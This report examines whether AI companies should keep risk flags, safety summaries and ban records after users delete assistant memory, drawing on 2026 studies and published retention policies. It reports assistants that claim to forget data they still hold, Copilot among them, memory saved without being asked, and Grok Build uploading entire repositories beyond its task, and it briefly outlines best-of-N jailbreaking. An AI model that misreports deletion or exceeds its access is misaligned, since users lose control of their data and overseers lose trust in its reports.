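# Should safety-relevant user history be exempt from user-controlled memory deletion?

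## What deleting an AI assistant's memory removes

An AI assistant's memory is the information it carries from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft) all offer some version of it, so a user who mentions a nut allergy in March can get a nut-free recipe in June without repeating it. All three also let users delete data, but "delete" covers several different operations, and the ordinary ones leave a good deal behind. Some of what remains is data that nobody wanted to keep. Companies keep some of it on purpose, partly because it may help prevent harm, and people disagree about whether companies should be able to do that against the user's wishes.

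Talking to an AI assistant does not change the weights of its underlying language model, which are the numbers set by training. Software around the model stores text from earlier conversations, selects pieces that look relevant to a new message, and feeds them to the model along with that message. This combined input is the model's context. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) therefore distinguishes deleting memories from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of training data from the weights. Deleting stored text is probably easier, but a single remark is rarely stored in only one place.

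### Where one remark can end up

A hypothetical user, Marta, tells ChatGPT late one night that the man upstairs has been drilling again and that she feels like kicking his door in. In the morning she is embarrassed and deletes the chat.

That command applies to the chat log, the stored text of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat disappears from her account view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are text that OpenAI has already unlinked from her account and text it must keep for security or legal reasons.

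ChatGPT may also have saved a separate memory during the conversation, such as "has a noise dispute with upstairs neighbour". Deleting the chat does not automatically delete that note, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The newer version of the memory feature also keeps a running summary of the user, based on many chats. Marta's might now mention bad sleep and trouble at home, and she would have to check it separately. The summary she can view leaves out some of what the assistant can draw on.

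If Marta uploaded a diary of the drilling, ChatGPT may have saved it to her Library, where it remains after she deletes the chat. Her complaint to the landlord is in Gmail, which she may have connected to the assistant. For Library files in business workspaces, OpenAI may keep backup copies for up to 30 more days after deletion.

Marta never sees the next two layers, which are risk flags and enforcement records. A risk flag is a mark or score recording that a system or a reviewer judged a user or conversation to be of concern. OpenAI's European privacy policy says the company processes data for purposes that include monitoring content to prevent misuse and preventing harm to the user or others. If a filter scored the line about the door as a possible threat, that score is a new record about Marta, based on her text but stored separately. An enforcement record shows that the provider warned,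 restricted or banned someone, with the reason and date. One angry sentence would probably not lead to one. If one exists, deleting the chat may well not remove it. ConductAtlas' *Post-Deletion Data Retention*, a third-party summary of OpenAI's policy, lists policy violations among the exceptions to deletion.

The last layer is the weights of later models. If Marta left the model-improvement setting on, OpenAI may train on her chats, and a trained model does not store them as database records that anyone could delete. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on assistants and agents with lasting memory, found that research on recoverability and erasure dealt mostly with model weights and much less with the memory stored outside them.

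### Four acts that people call deletion

Users can act on these layers in four ways. The table gives ChatGPT's documented behaviour for each, with the third split in two because its parts work differently.

| What the user does | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat log, within 30 days, subject to the exceptions above | Saved memories made from the chat, Library files, content in connected apps |
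| Deletes a saved memory | The note itself, though logs of it may last up to 30 days | The original chat and mentions in other chats |
| Switches off "Reference chat history" | Information drawn from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| Uses a temporary chat | Nothing that already exists; the new chat adds no memories | Older chats and memories, plus a copy of the new chat for up to 30 days |
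| Makes a legal erasure request | Personal data in any layer, in principle | Whatever the law allows or obliges the company to keep |

Some of these controls are easy to misread. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but doesn't delete the source. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from old chats still in the history. A temporary chat can read existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalised kind at the start, and saving it turns it into an ordinary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, both kinds of temporary chat still allow limited use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

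According to Ohrimenko, Gemini lets users delete a single prompt, which ChatGPT does not, while Copilot lets them delete whole conversations and individual saved memories. She tried these controls and found gaps in each product. In Copilot, she deleted a fact from the saved memories and was assured that the assistant would not retain it, but Copilot then retrieved it from the chat history.

A legal request is the only one of the four acts aimed at records the user cannot see. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person can ask an organisation to erase personal data about them, which includes risk flags and bans as well as chats. Such requests also have limits. In its privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, OpenAI promises to remove data within 30 days, except for data it keeps longer for "legitimate security, safety, or legal reasons".

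### Why derived text is hard to delete

Even if Marta deletes the chat, the saved memory and the diary, text that the model wrote later with the remark in its context may still reveal it. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who says "I live in Paris" and then asks for other kinds of help. The later answers reflect the city without always naming it, so a reader can still work it out from the remaining messages after the user deletes the two that mention Paris.

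Her definition of proper deletion follows from the example. A message m taints a later message m′ if m was in the context when the model wrote m′, or if a chain of such steps leads from m to m′. The dependence set Dep(m) contains m and everything it taints, and properly deleting m means deleting all of Dep(m) and nothing else. This definition is strict because it counts a reply as tainted even if the earlier message was in the context but didn't affect it. Dep(m) can also grow quickly. Many assistants always include the latest exchange in the context of the next reply, so each reply taints the one after it, and deleting an early message means deleting the rest of the conversation.

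Searching for similar text and deleting the matches avoids that drawback, but it misses some of what the user wanted deleted and removes some of what they wanted to keep. Ohrimenko tested it on 20 invented personas. With a moderately loose threshold for a match, the assistant still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts, while its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. To match the deletion rate of her own system, which tracks dependence, she had to loosen the threshold further, and accuracy on the kept facts dropped to 25.8%.

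### What the 2026 tests found

The simplest way for a user to delete a memory is to ask the assistant to forget it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, plus a model that received the whole dialogue, on 135 requests to forget something, spread across 50 long synthetic dialogues. A request passed only if the fact was removed, did not resurface under trick questions, and unrelated memories were left intact. The best configuration passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Often the request never reached the stored data. One basic system had no way to delete anything, so it stored the request as another message. Another system deleted facts it had not been asked to delete, including a street address.

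Ohrimenko's own trial of spoken requests had a similar result. An assistant with ordinary memory correctly answered every question about a set of personal facts before it was asked to forget them, and 96% or 98.5% afterwards, depending on the model. On a second set of facts, one model's accuracy rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because the request to forget had just repeated the fact. This baseline assistant had only an instruction to remove things when asked, so the result is evidence against relying on spoken requests, but not against a delete button that acts on the database.

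Deleting the stored record directly works better, but it leaves other copies intact. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in chat histories, had a model condense the chats into key facts, and then erased the codes from the original text. An attacker could still extract the code from the condensed version in about 20% of cases, roughly the same rate as with no deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, deleting the summary, or blacking out the code in it each reduced the rate to zero. The deletion test used only 50 histories, and a random code is easier to track than a grudge against a neighbour, which a summary can word in many ways.

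Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, assumed a much stronger attacker, one who steals every file and the current encryption keys after the deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a model write the memory. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of them. Encrypting each record under its own key and destroying the deleted message's key only reduced this to 67, because the model had copied the secrets into its own notes. They also found that when mem0, a widely used open-source memory tool, deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

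The proposed remedy is software that computes the key for each note from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. Destroying the key of Marta's message would then make every note derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. In the test, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

Thorough erasure removes every note that draws on a deleted message, including notes the user had no reason to delete. If a note draws on f messages and users delete a random fraction p of all messages, the note survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. At p = 1%, a note written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from a hundred has about a 37% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured losses close to these predictions: deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived notes when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8%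 when it worked from four messages at a time. Having the model rewrite the lost notes from the surviving text restored the quality of its answers. Thorough erasure therefore looks feasible, at least for a company that designs its memory system for it from the start.

Even that leaves a gap, because some of the clues to a secret were never derived from it. Marta may have asked on other days about earplugs, a landlord's duties and how to stay calm on the stairs. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) created 456 fictional secrets with trails of this kind. After the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it were deleted, a model given the remaining clues still worked out the answer in 85–99% of cases. Letting a model pick ten further messages to delete reduced this to 39–76%, although three well-chosen deletions would have been enough on average. The assistants' own answers understated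 how much could still be inferred from memory. In one simple memory store, the assistant could answer only 8–11% of the questions after the deletions, while the remaining clues were enough to answer 41–46%.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the trails themselves, and it is unknown how often such trails occur in ordinary life. Apart from Ohrimenko's product examples, all these experiments used research or open-source systems, so the percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The field is also young. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving memories and 66 with forgetting them.

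### The question

The leftovers in these experiments, such as a stale summary or a deleted row in a history table, protect no one, and better engineering should remove them. Risk flags and enforcement records are a harder case because the company has a reason to keep them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks "may only become visible across multiple interactions". One remark about a door means little, but ten over a month, along with a question about when the neighbour gets home, might indicate a serious risk. A user who deletes each chat as it ends would erase that pattern.

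However, a flag on Marta's remark is also derived text. If Ohrimenko's definition were extended from messages to every record, Dep(m) would include the flag just as it includes a summary, so complete deletion would remove both. Keeping the flag requires an exemption, a rule under which a record survives the user's deletion command or erasure request. The exemption could cover only the flag or also the words that prompted it. It could let the model use the record in later chats or allow only a reviewer to open it.

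In the following sections, "safety-relevant history" means any record about a user that is kept because it may help prevent harm by or to that user. Which layers of this history, if any, should be kept when the user deletes the assistant's memory?

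## What AI companies keep after a user deletes

The large AI companies already exempt some safety-relevant history from deletion. They usually promise to remove a deleted chat within about 30 days, with exceptions for safety, security and legal duties. Companies must comply with legal duties such as subpoenas, but they choose their own safety exceptions, which vary. OpenAI writes short notes that ChatGPT can use in later chats, while Anthropic keeps the text that set off a filter and, for some customers, everything for a month. Several others reserve the right to keep what they need without saying for how long.

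### Notes for the model to use later

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes on earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. Suppose Marta had gone beyond one angry line and written on several nights that she wanted to hurt the man upstairs. A model OpenAI trained for safety reasoning could then record this in a note. A week later, she opens a new chat and asks how to get past a door chain. The question looks ordinary on its own, since people lock themselves out. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can take it into account and may try to calm her down, withhold the details or steer her towards something safer.

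The summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber security. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much past conversation might be relevant and how long the model should use it. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only for a limited time and does not intend them for general personalisation or long-term memory.

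OpenAI tested the changes in simulated high-risk conversations, measuring how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs appeared in separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, rose by 52% where the danger was to other people and by 39% where it was to the user. In long single conversations, the gains were 16% for danger to others and 50% for danger to the user. OpenAI also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, which scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

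The results suggest that ChatGPT can use earlier context to detect warning signs it would otherwise miss, but they don't show how many people the feature protects. OpenAI designed the cases and decided what counted as a safe response, and real people's intentions may be less clear than those in the test scripts. The company also didn't report the starting rates, so a 52% relative rise could mean going from 40% safe responses to about 61%, or from 60% to about 91%. It also didn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the extra training it gave ChatGPT on using them.

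False alarms are a bigger gap in the evidence, because a test made up of dangerous cases can't measure how often the system writes a note about someone harmless. OpenAI calls the dangerous cases uncommon, so even a small error rate could produce more notes about harmless people than about dangerous ones. It is reassuring that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries in everyday chats. But that comparison reveals little about how ChatGPT would treat someone who asks a borderline question, such as Marta, who may have made peace with her neighbour long before she asks about the door chain.

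The average factuality score of 4.34 doesn't rule out serious mistakes either. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, about two-thirds of the summaries could have had a small flaw and the rest been perfect, or about one in six could have been completely wrong and the rest perfect. A summary that mistook the plot of Marta's crime novel for a real plan would count as completely wrong.

Turning memory off does not turn off OpenAI's safety summaries. OpenAI says on its memory help page that limited safety uses of context are separate from the personalisation controls. It also gives safety as one reason for keeping logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The announcement and the help pages on memory and temporary chats don't specify exactly how long a safety summary is kept, whether users can read or correct it, or whether deleting a chat deletes the summary made from it. It is therefore unclear whether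 the summaries are exempt from deletion.

OpenAI may have a good reason to be vague about how long it keeps the summary, because someone planning harm could wait for it to expire. That reason applies less to whether deleting a chat also deletes its summary. A user who deletes a chat about a night when they felt suicidal would reasonably want to know whether a summary of it remains.

### Text and scores kept after a flag

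Anthropic does publish its retention periods, in *How long do you store my data?* The limit for an ordinary deleted chat is 30 days. If Marta had typed her line about the door to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and an automated system had flagged the chat as a violation of the usage policy, the company could keep the chat for up to two years and the system's ratings of it, called classification scores, for up to seven.

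Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same two periods for business customers. Anthropic deletes their incognito chats within 30 days unless its system flags them, in which case it keeps them longer. In both documents, Anthropic adds that it may keep chats as necessary to combat violations of its policy, so the two-year limit may not always hold.

An automated flag is enough to start the retention period. Anthropic does not mention any need for a person to confirm the flag, or say whether it deletes the data early if a reviewer finds the flag was wrong. This matters for jokes, fiction and angry remarks, which a filter can easily misclassify.

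Because the two periods differ, Anthropic may hold a score for Marta's chat from the third year to the seventh without the chat itself. This is better for her privacy in one way, since nobody can read what she wrote, but it also means nobody can check the score. If she complained in the fifth year that she had been joking, a reviewer would have no text to compare the score with.

A company can also keep a long record of a conversation for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm. If a Claude user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years, which is longer than it says it keeps the text of a flagged chat. An exemption for safety would not justify keeping data for those reasons.

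Google keeps some text longer than Anthropic does. Human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, partly to improve the product and partly to enforce Google's rules. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), deleting a chat does not remove a copy that reviewers have already seen, and Google keeps such copies for up to three years. Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a later deletion doesn't reach them.

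Such a copy can help Google improve a filter, but it would be much less useful for noticing that Marta's remarks were getting worse, because Google would no longer know they came from the same account. It is therefore a poor example of safety-relevant user history, even though it survives deletion. Removing the link to the account also protects privacy only partly, since a chat can contain names, addresses and other details that identify the writer.

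Gemini users can prevent some of this in advance by turning off Keep Activity, the setting that controls whether Google saves chats to their account's activity history. Their future chats then won't go to human reviewers for product improvement unless they send feedback. Google can still use those chats to protect itself, its users and the public, and human reviewers may help with that.

Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default and lets users delete them at any time. Its reviewers may read a conversation when they suspect a breach of the code of conduct, and users cannot opt out of that review. Microsoft's Copilot privacy FAQ gives no retention period for conversations under review and does not make clear what happens if a user deletes one during the review.

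Microsoft designed Copilot not to personalise answers using health-related information from past chats, except in the optional Copilot Health feature. This protects people who don't want an illness to affect later answers. It probably also means that a mention of suicidal thoughts in March would not make Copilot more careful in June, which is the problem OpenAI built its summaries to solve.

### Keeping everything for a short time

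To find a pattern spread over hundreds of requests, a company has to keep even those that looked harmless when they arrived. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives this reason for a rule it introduced on 9 June 2026.

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic now requires these customers to accept 30 days of retention if they use its Mythos-class models, which initially included Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule also covers future models that Anthropic judges to be similarly capable, and it applies whether customers reach the models directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Ordinary subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

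Anthropic's main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each failed attempt may look like a clumsy question, but together they are clearly an attack. The company also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns. It deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise, and by default no employee can read it.

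The argument is convincing for attacks that take hours or days. It is weaker for a slow espionage campaign, which could last many months and leave only its most recent part in the 30-day window, unless something in it triggers a flag. Customers who want Anthropic's strongest models must also accept less privacy, even if they have done nothing suspicious, though they can avoid the rule by using its other models. OpenAI cited the same difficulty with patterns in its 2026 announcement on zero data retention, but that announcement was about offering the arrangement for frontier models, so 30 days of storage may not be the only possible answer.

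Consumer products have similarly short retention periods. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats, and chats held while Keep Activity is off, for 72 hours. It uses them to answer the user, with the last 24 hours as context, and to protect the service and the public. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days, ten times as long. Neither company supports its choice with figures on how long after a chat it finds abuse, so outsiders can't easily tell whether 30 days is necessary or just convenient.

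### Bans and open-ended exceptions

Enforcement records have the strongest practical reason to survive deletion, since a banned user could otherwise erase the ban. Companies are also least specific about these records. If OpenAI bans an account or particular content for breaking its usage policies, it may keep the data to protect its services from further abuse. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists factors that affect how long the company keeps personal data, including the data's sensitivity and the harm that unauthorised disclosure could cause, but gives no specific retention period for bans. OpenAI also keeps a record of every erasure request so that it can verify that it complied.

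SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok assistant and formerly xAI, doesn't let anyone it has removed from the service use it again. It can hardly enforce this without keeping a record of whom it removed. But SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to keep deleted user content beyond 30 days only when the law requires it. The May 2026 version of its privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*, has a wider exception for "legal, compliance, or safety purposes". xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) had a similar one. A user who read only the terms could easily conclude that SpaceXSI doesn't keep deleted chats for safety, even though the privacy policy allows it.

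Meta reserves even more freedom to keep data. In a clause of its general privacy policy reproduced by ConductAtlas, Meta says it may keep information to prevent harm, investigate possible violations and promote safety, and that it decides how long case by case. It describes its retention of data from the Meta AI app in much the same way. Even ordinary deletion can take up to 90 days, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas. Meta AI also has a smaller problem with leftover copies, as Meta warns that the assistant may still mention a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently.

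Character.AI is a companion chatbot service where people talk with invented characters. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy*, a third-party summary of its privacy policy, found no maximum retention period and warned that the company could justify keeping data indefinitely, for example to enforce its agreements. ConductAtlas' *Popular Characters Post-Deletion Retention* notes that Character.AI may also keep a public character running after its creator deletes their account. This keeps the character available to other users and has no obvious connection with safety.

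Deciding case by case lets a company keep evidence of a serious threat for years and delete a minor insult after a week, which a single fixed period would not allow. But users can't predict how long a record will be kept, and outsiders can't show that a company has kept something too long if it never set a limit. Anthropic sets a different maximum for each type of record, which avoids part of this problem and still allows earlier deletion.

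### The rules side by side

In the table, "none stated" means that the company's published rules discussed above give no period or no way to opt out. The company may still have an internal rule.

| Company | What it may keep | Trigger | Maximum period | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety summaries | Context relevant to suicide, self-harm or harm to others | "Limited time"; no figure stated | Not by turning memory off |
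| OpenAI | Logs of deleted saved memories | Deletion of a saved memory | 30 days | None stated |
| OpenAI | Data on banned content or accounts | A ban for breaking usage policies | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic | Text of flagged chats | An automated flag | 2 years | None stated |
| Anthropic | Classification scores | An automated flag | 7 years | None stated |
| Anthropic | All prompts and outputs of business customers who otherwise have zero data retention | Use of a Mythos-class model | 30 days, or longer after a flag | Only by using other models |
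| Google | Copies of reviewed chats | Human review | 3 years | Partly, for future product-improvement reviews |
| Google | Temporary chats, and chats with Keep Activity off | Every such chat | 72 hours, apart from feedback and other exceptions | No |
| Google | Data needed for security or abuse prevention | Google's assessment of need | None stated | None stated |
| Microsoft | Copilot chats under review | Suspected breach of the code of conduct | None stated | No opt-out from the review |
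| Meta | Information for preventing harm or investigating violations | A case-by-case decision | None stated | None stated |
| SpaceXSI | Deleted chats needed for safety | The company's assessment of need | None stated | None stated |
| Character.AI | Data needed to enforce agreements or meet legal duties | The company's assessment of need | None stated | None stated |

The periods are not directly comparable because Google's three years apply to copies it has separated from an account, while Anthropic's seven apply to scores without the text. A shorter period can also be more intrusive, since a safety summary that lasts a month and changes how ChatGPT answers could affect Marta more than a score that sits unused until 2033.

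Users also have to trust that the company follows its own rules. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from the company now called SpaceXAI, was uploading customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, promised to delete all the uploaded data, saying that "Zero anything whatsoever will remain". Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion independently. The deletion of risk flags and safety summaries is even harder to check, because a user may never learn that the company made them.

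## What counts as safety-relevant history

The records companies keep to help prevent harm range from a reviewer's considered finding to a model's guess. Marta's file could contain six kinds of record, some much easier for her to correct than others.

| Record | What it means, if accurate | How it could be wrong | Could Marta contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed violation | A reviewer read her message and found that it broke a rule | The reviewer missed the context, or someone else typed the message | Yes, if the company tells her and still has the text |
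| Enforcement record | The company warned, restricted or banned her, for a stated reason | The ban happened, but the reason for it was mistaken | Usually, through an appeal |
| Automated score | Her message resembled threats, or another category of harmful text | The model misread a joke, a quotation or fiction | Rarely, because she doesn't see the score |
| Inference about intent | She meant to hurt her neighbour | She never meant it, or she has changed her mind | Only if she can read it, and then it is her word against the model's |
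| Disclosure of distress | She said that she felt suicidal | She was writing about someone else, or she has recovered | She could add an update if she knew about the record |
| Ambiguous request | She asked how to get past a door chain | She had locked herself out | There is nothing to contest until someone connects it with another event |

### Facts and predictions

Confirmed violations and bans record past events. An automated score rates text that someone has already written, but a company may also use it to predict what that person will do next. Scores are much less reliable for predicting behavior than for rating existing text.

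OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a flag can become a confirmed violation. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff then read it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems may miss intent or nuance, which is also a good reason to store a reviewer's finding separately from the flag that prompted it.

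A ban does not by itself show that a person is dangerous. The reasons for bans listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated policy violations, but also opening an account from an unsupported location. Companies also reverse some bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The share was about 4% in the second half of 2024, based on its *Platform Security* (2025).

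Neither percentage measures how often bans are wrong, because only about 3% of banned users appealed in each period. Users with a good case were probably more likely to appeal, though some may have moved to another service instead. Still, 42,000 reversals in six months is a lot. If an exemption kept the record of each ban but not of its reversal, these users' histories would still show the mistaken bans.

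Scores depend on where a company sets the threshold. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. For the launch of Claude Fable 5, the company deliberately made its biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A user's question about their lab results might therefore have triggered the classifier in July but not in September. The announcement doesn't specify whether these triggers count as the policy flags whose scores Anthropic can keep for seven years. If they do, a score means little without a record of which classifier version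 produced it.

Contesting a score also requires the text or image behind it. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports on Gaggle, software that scans what pupils write and store on school accounts. In Lawrence, Kansas, it flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity, and the pictures automatically disappeared from the students' Google Drives. Students with their own backups used them to show that the alarm was false. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the company was testing with business customers in August 2026, handles this better because the customer keeps the content and can share it to support an appeal. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. A consumer who has deleted a chat may no longer have the content to support an appeal.

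Even an accurate record may be a poor basis for prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that used data such as health records to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Only 6–17% of the people the models labelled high-risk went on to have the predicted outcome. The models also failed to flag 18–55% of the people who had that outcome.

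Spittal and colleagues then calculated how a somewhat better model, whose high-risk label multiplied the odds of the outcome by ten, would perform in different groups. Among people leaving hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom return with self-harm within a year, 66% of the labels would be right. For suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is 0.01%, only 0.1% of the labels would be right. The researchers concluded that such models are too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm. Chats may contain clues that hospital records lack, but an AI company trying to predict suicide among all its users would face the same problem because suicide is rare.

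### Danger to others and danger to oneself

Keeping a record against a user's wishes is easier to justify when deleting it would mainly put someone else at risk. If Marta deletes evidence that she plans to attack her neighbour, the risk is mainly to him, whereas deleting a chat about her own suicidal thoughts mainly puts her at risk. However, someone in a crisis may delete things they would later want an assistant to know.

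Suicidal intent is also presumably much more common among users than plans for serious violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That would be 150,000 people a week on a service with 100 million weekly users.

Companies also usually respond to the two dangers differently. ChatGPT offers crisis lines to people at risk of suicide. If someone threatens others, OpenAI may ban them or refer them to the police. But a record made to protect someone can also lead to coercion. Lurye reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health emergencies.

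Deleting a threat is ambiguous. At a Florida school that was testing Lightspeed Alert, another monitoring program, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. The software had already caught it, and staff removed the students within minutes, according to a classmate Lurye interviewed. The students may have been hiding a plan, or they may have regretted a stupid remark. A company that treated deletion as a warning sign would penalise people who had second thoughts.

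### Testing the definition on hard cases

A definition based on subject matter would be far too broad, because assistants' ordinary memories contain a lot of sensitive material. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had written 96% of them without a detectable explicit request from the user. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as fears or goals, and 35% of the 65 participants with saved memories had health information in theirs.

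Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined a larger set of 12,112 memories from 766 users. Forty-six users had memories in Garimella's highly sensitive category, which included mental health crises, addiction and domestic violence. One memory listed six psychiatric drugs, most with their doses. GPT-5 labelled the memories and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, so the exact counts are uncertain.

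ChatGPT saved these memories for personalisation, so they aren't safety-relevant history. But if a company could exempt anything that mentioned mental health or violence, it could keep many of them after the user deleted them. A record's purpose is a better test than its topic, though purpose alone is still too loose, because almost any fact about a person might help prevent some harm. A company should also have to name the specific harm and the kind of record it is keeping. An ambiguous request would then fall outside the definition until something connected it to a danger, unless the company was keeping everyone's messages for a short period, as Anthropic does with its strongest models.

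If Marta is a crime novelist, a flag for violent content may describe her chapter correctly but be completely wrong about her. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes a student in Vancouver, Washington, who had to see the principal because Gaggle had flagged her short story, which contained a mildly violent scene.

Models that write notes about users can make similar mistakes. In Dash and colleagues' study, one person asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently an invented character, a more interesting job, and ChatGPT saved the new job as a fact. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the memories, and it rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, although some of the low ratings arose because it couldn't see files users had uploaded. OpenAI's own factuality score for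 its safety summaries was less than perfect, so they may contain errors of this kind too.

A novelist might want the company to keep a reviewer's note that the violence in her writing was fictional. Without it, her next chapter could be flagged and reviewed again. If her deletion command removed the note but left the exempt flags in place, she would be worse off than if she had deleted nothing.

A security researcher and a criminal may both ask for code that exploits a flaw. The difference is often whether the system's owner has given permission, which the chat may not show. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's safeguards may flag legitimate security work and temporarily limit access. Users can ask for access back before the usual seven days are over, and a researcher can contest the flag with a contract or a letter from a client. OpenAI also approves some people and organisations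 in advance for sensitive security work. A record of that approval is also safety-relevant, and it counts in the user's favour.

On a shared family account, the record may be about the wrong person. Suppose Marta's teenage son uses her account to write a threat about a classmate. The company sees one user, and if it bans her, it may also ban her other accounts. OpenAI faces a similar problem with businesses that use its cybersecurity models. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Families who share one login have no obvious equivalent to these identifiers.

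Records also contain information about people who have never used the account. Garimella found that 5.8% of the memories identified someone other than the user, such as a child or a former partner. The man upstairs may appear in Marta's file as a victim or a nuisance, and he cannot find out which.

A past suicidal crisis is harder to classify, because a record of it can be useful but can also mislead, even when it is accurate. Spittal and colleagues report that the yearly rate of hospital-treated self-harm is 1.5% in the general population and 16% among people who have recently left hospital after self-harm. A recent crisis therefore matters, even though 84% of that group do not return with self-harm within the year. These figures apply to hospital patients and may not hold for people who only wrote about suicidal thoughts.

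Even a recent record can be inexact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that alerts a contact the user has chosen when the user seems to be in serious danger. Trained staff review every alert before it goes out, but the company warns that an alert may still not reflect exactly what the user is going through. A record of a crisis should therefore include the date and describe what the user wrote, without labeling the user with a lasting trait such as "suicidal".

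### How often a flag would be right

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the behavior it detects is rare. If an assistant has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence, a detector that catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 950 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags will be right.

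The example's numbers are hypothetical, but the formula is general. If p is the share of users who are dangerous, s the share of them the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). For half the flags in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI compares this difficulty to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

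The same detector would do much better at finding suicidal distress. If 0.15% of users showed signs of it, about 59% of the flags would be correct. But a correct flag would show only that someone had written about suicidal plans or intent, and predicting an attempt would still be much harder.

Keeping flags could help a great deal if each new one were independent of the last. In the violence example, after a second independent check, about 900 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones would have two flags, so 90% of the users with two flags would be dangerous. This is a strong reason to keep history, since a company that erased the first flag could not recognise the second as a repeat.

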